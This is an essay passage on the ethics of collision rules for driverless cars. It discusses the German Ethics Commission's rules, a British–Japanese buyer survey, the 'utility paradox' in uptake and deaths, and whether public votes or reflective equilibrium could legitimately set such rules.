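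Under the commission's rules, a car must damage property or hit an animal if this prevents injury to a person. It may not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't, which protects bystanders whatever users would prefer.

The commission was less certain about whether the number of victims should matter. It held that nobody may offset one life against several in an emergency, but that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest when it is ordered. The commission said this justification holds only if the programming lowers every road user's risk "in equal measure". It can't do that for people who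 only ride or only walk. The members could not agree about cases in which several lives are already in danger.

They also left the passenger's position unclear. The commission said that the law must not oblige car users to give up their lives for others. In one of its examples, a car on a hillside road can either drive over the edge or head towards several children playing in its way. The passenger has no duty to die, but if the children count as uninvolved, the car must not sacrifice them, so neither path satisfies both principles.

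None of the commission's twenty rules provides for owners to choose a crash setting, but Nyholm suggests that there might be general limits within which some owners could be more altruistic than others. On the smooth knob, the law could cap the passenger's weight at 0.5 and let owners lower it. Such a cap would fit the 2022 European regulation that forbids ranking life outside the vehicle below life inside it. It would also weaken Gogoll and Müller's argument. Even if every altruistic owner turned the knob back up to the limit, all cars would weigh lives equally, which is roughly what Gogoll and Müller want the state to impose.

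An owner who rides alone can accept extra risk to protect strangers, but not on behalf of a passenger, least of all a friend's child. The car would therefore have to return to equal weights whenever somebody else got in.

A chatbot company could divide its choices similarly. It could let adult users decide whether it tells a relative when they show signs of suicidal distress, because the privacy and the life at stake are both their own. But a setting that stopped the company from reporting threats against others would appeal most to users who meant to carry them out, and the people threatened would have no say.

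The commission's report became the basis for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021. The Act requires driverless cars to have an accident-prevention system, but Kirchmair criticises it for not regulating moral dilemmas comprehensively. He reads the European Convention on Human Rights as obliging states to do so, because they must take measures to protect life.

### What buyers in Britain and Japan would accept

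A rule for driverless cars protects bystanders only if people buy cars that follow it. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan through online job and research platforms. Participants imagined buying a car in ten years, when a driverless one would cost the same as an ordinary one and be much safer. They could choose a car that always saved the most people, always saved pedestrians, always saved its occupants, or picked at random.

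| Rule preferred for one's own car | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Save pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |

People's preferences for their own car were close to what they wanted for everyone. In Britain, 55.3 per cent thought that all cars should save the most people, about ten percentage points more than preferred that rule for their own car. In Japan, 54.6 per cent thought that all cars should save pedestrians, slightly fewer than wanted such a car for themselves. The conflict between the two preferences was much milder than in the American surveys of 2015. The order of the questions may partly explain this, because participants chose the rule for all cars last, after imagining relatives both inside and outside the car.

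Thinking of relatives changed many answers. When participants imagined a young family member who would often be a passenger, the share who wanted a car that saved its occupants rose to 57 per cent in Britain and 40.2 per cent in Japan. When they imagined one who would often be a pedestrian, the share who wanted a car that saved pedestrians rose to 50 per cent in Britain and 74.3 per cent in Japan. The same parent could easily give both answers, because a child can be a passenger on one trip and a pedestrian on another.

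At the start of the survey, participants had read that driverless cars would need programming in advance for collisions, but not yet what the possible rules were. At that point, 74 per cent of the British and 82 per cent of the Japanese said they were likely to buy one. This fell to 47 per cent of the British if all cars had to protect their occupants, and to 60 per cent of the Japanese if all cars had to save pedestrians. The average likelihood of buying among British participants fell from 5.1 out of 7 at the start to about 4.1, both under the rule that protected occupants and under one that saved the most people.

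Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting owners choose would lead to the highest sales, but they did not ask how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings. The 74 per cent answered before reading about rules that save some people instead of others, so some of the later reluctance may have come from reading about the trade-off rather than from having no choice about it.

Another of their results supports the conclusion better. 76.9 per cent in Britain and 78.9 per cent in Japan were likely to buy under at least one of the three rules, so a market that offered all three might keep nearly everyone. That inference still assumes people care only about their own car. Someone who would buy a car that saves pedestrians if every car in the country did the same might not want to own the only one.

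The researchers estimated the monetary value of these preferences by having participants choose between pairs of cars with different rules, priced at £15,000, £19,000 or £23,000. They estimated that the British would need a discount of £10,700 to take a car that saved pedestrians instead of one that saved the most people, while the Japanese would pay £4,180 extra for the car that saved pedestrians. The British figure is an extrapolation, since no two cars in the survey differed in price by more than £8,000. The estimates still suggest that a manufacturer would struggle to sell the same car in both countries.

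### When a better rule costs lives

Takaguchi and colleagues use the term "utility paradox" for the possibility that a rule meant to save the most lives could cost lives by keeping people in ordinary cars. In an invented example, human driving kills 100 people a year for every million cars. Driverless cars kill 10 under a rule that buyers like and 9 under a better rule. If *u* is the share of cars that are driverless, then

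deaths under the liked rule = 10*u* + 100(1 − *u*)

deaths under the better rule = 9*u* + 100(1 − *u*)

If 70 per cent of cars are driverless, the liked rule leads to 7 + 30 = 37 deaths. With the same uptake, the better rule leads to 36.3. But if the better rule puts off more than one buyer in 91, uptake falls below about 69 per cent and more people die than under the liked rule.

This result depends mainly on how much more dangerous human drivers are. If they killed 20 people instead of 100, the better rule would keep its advantage until uptake fell below about 64 per cent. The result also depends on the gap between the two rules. If human drivers still killed 100 people but the better rule led to 5 deaths instead of 9, the limit would be about 66 per cent.

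The example also assumes that everyone who refuses a driverless car keeps driving. Some might take the bus, and others might ride in a robotaxi that follows a rule they would never have chosen for their own car. The example covers only one year as well. Once every car was driverless, the better rule would save one life in ten, regardless of what buyers thought of it.

The total number of deaths doesn't show who dies. Suppose pedestrians make up 30 of the 100 people killed by human driving, 6 of the 10 killed under the liked rule and 3 of the 9 killed under the better one. Suppose also that the better rule reduces uptake from 70 to 65 per cent.

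| Deaths a year per million cars | Liked rule, 70% uptake | Better rule, 65% uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| People in cars | 23.8 | 28.4 |
| Total | 37.0 | 40.9 |

Nearly four more people die under the better rule, but fewer pedestrians do. Many of the extra victims are drivers who turned down a safer car, though some are their passengers. On these figures, pedestrians have good reason to insist on the better rule. But if uptake fell to 60 per cent, 13.8 pedestrians would die, and pedestrians too would be safer if the government gave buyers the rule they liked.

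A buyer who says "Let my car favour me, or I'll drive myself and put you in more danger" is making a threat, and there is something ugly about that. A regulator can make much the same argument by predicting what buyers will do, and may have to give in to their reluctance without believing that they are entitled to the rule they want.

Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could let owners choose at first and mandate a rule once driverless cars have largely replaced the others. A government would have to announce this plan at the start, or early buyers would pay for a protective car and later lose the protection. But the announcement might put some of them off, which the delay was supposed to prevent. The government couldn't solve this problem by forcing everyone into driverless cars if it followed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which held that greater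 safety alone can't justify doing so.

### Would a vote settle it?

Nyholm points out that nobody could plausibly defend a rule under which other people's cars minimise harm while their own protects them. A vote on a single rule for all cars excludes that option, which is a clear advantage over a survey of buyers.

Bracanović objects that the majority isn't necessarily right, as debates about euthanasia and capital punishment show. If the British and the Japanese each voted the way the survey samples answered, a car that could save either its two passengers or one pedestrian, but not both, would have to kill the pedestrian in London and the passengers in Tokyo. The two countries could live with different rules, but the votes would not show that either rule was right.

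People who disagree about the right rule may still need a common one, and a fair procedure gives the losers a reason to accept the result even if they still think it's mistaken. But a fair procedure doesn't justify every result. If most voters drive and few walk, the drivers shouldn't be able to vote away protection for pedestrians, so a minimum level of protection for the public has to be set before the vote.

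The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the wider call to "democratize" AI by involving more people directly in more decisions about it. He argues that this participation doesn't meet a real need for legitimacy and duplicates the work of existing institutions. He adds that it takes resources, which can create new injustices, and that the public may overlook moral problems of its own making. He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

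These are good reasons not to hold a referendum on every weight in a planner. They are weaker reasons against a single public decision on the minimum, because a crash rule distributes a risk of death among people who can't refuse it, and few technical choices need public authority more. A government could make taking part easier by paying a random sample of citizens to study the question over several weekends. A regulator could then set the detailed weights within the limits the citizens recommended.

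However people take part, whether they accept a rule is a different question from whether it is ethically acceptable. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that studies of acceptance miss some of what matters morally about a risk, while ethical analyses usually leave out the opinions of the people affected. Taebi proposes combining the two through wide reflective equilibrium, a method from Rawls that involves comparing judgements about particular cases with general principles and background theories, and revising whatever fits badly until they support one another.

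Someone using this method might begin with the principle that cars should save the most lives, and then learn that most of the Japanese respondents disagreed. Their answers are a reason to ask why they disagreed, though they don't refute the principle. If the respondents think pedestrians should not bear a danger that cars create, the principle may need an exception. If they were reacting to recent news about elderly drivers hitting pedestrians, which Takaguchi and colleagues mention as a possible influence, it may not. People can also use principles to correct opinions. An answer that someone reverses after imagining a nephew in the back seat deserves less weight than one they keep.

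The method can also include people whom no survey reaches. Taebi's main example is a nuclear waste site shared by several countries, where the risk crosses borders and outlasts everyone who could vote on it. Cars raise a smaller version of the problem. A two-year-old can't answer a questionnaire about a car that will still be on the road when she walks to school, and an owner may eventually sell that car to a country whose citizens never voted on the rule it follows. Because these people can't be counted in the survey or vote, someone has to argue on their behalf.

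Even a vote that included everybody could lead to a poor decision if the question were too narrow. Moesker and Pesch (2025), in *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, studied three projects to turn used water back into drinking water. They concluded that even an ideal form of participation would not ensure that such a technology was ethically acceptable, because people might never examine the problem it was meant to solve. Similarly, citizens voting on crash rules would choose only whom a car should hit, even though a lower speed limit or a wider pavement might save more pedestrians than any of the rules.
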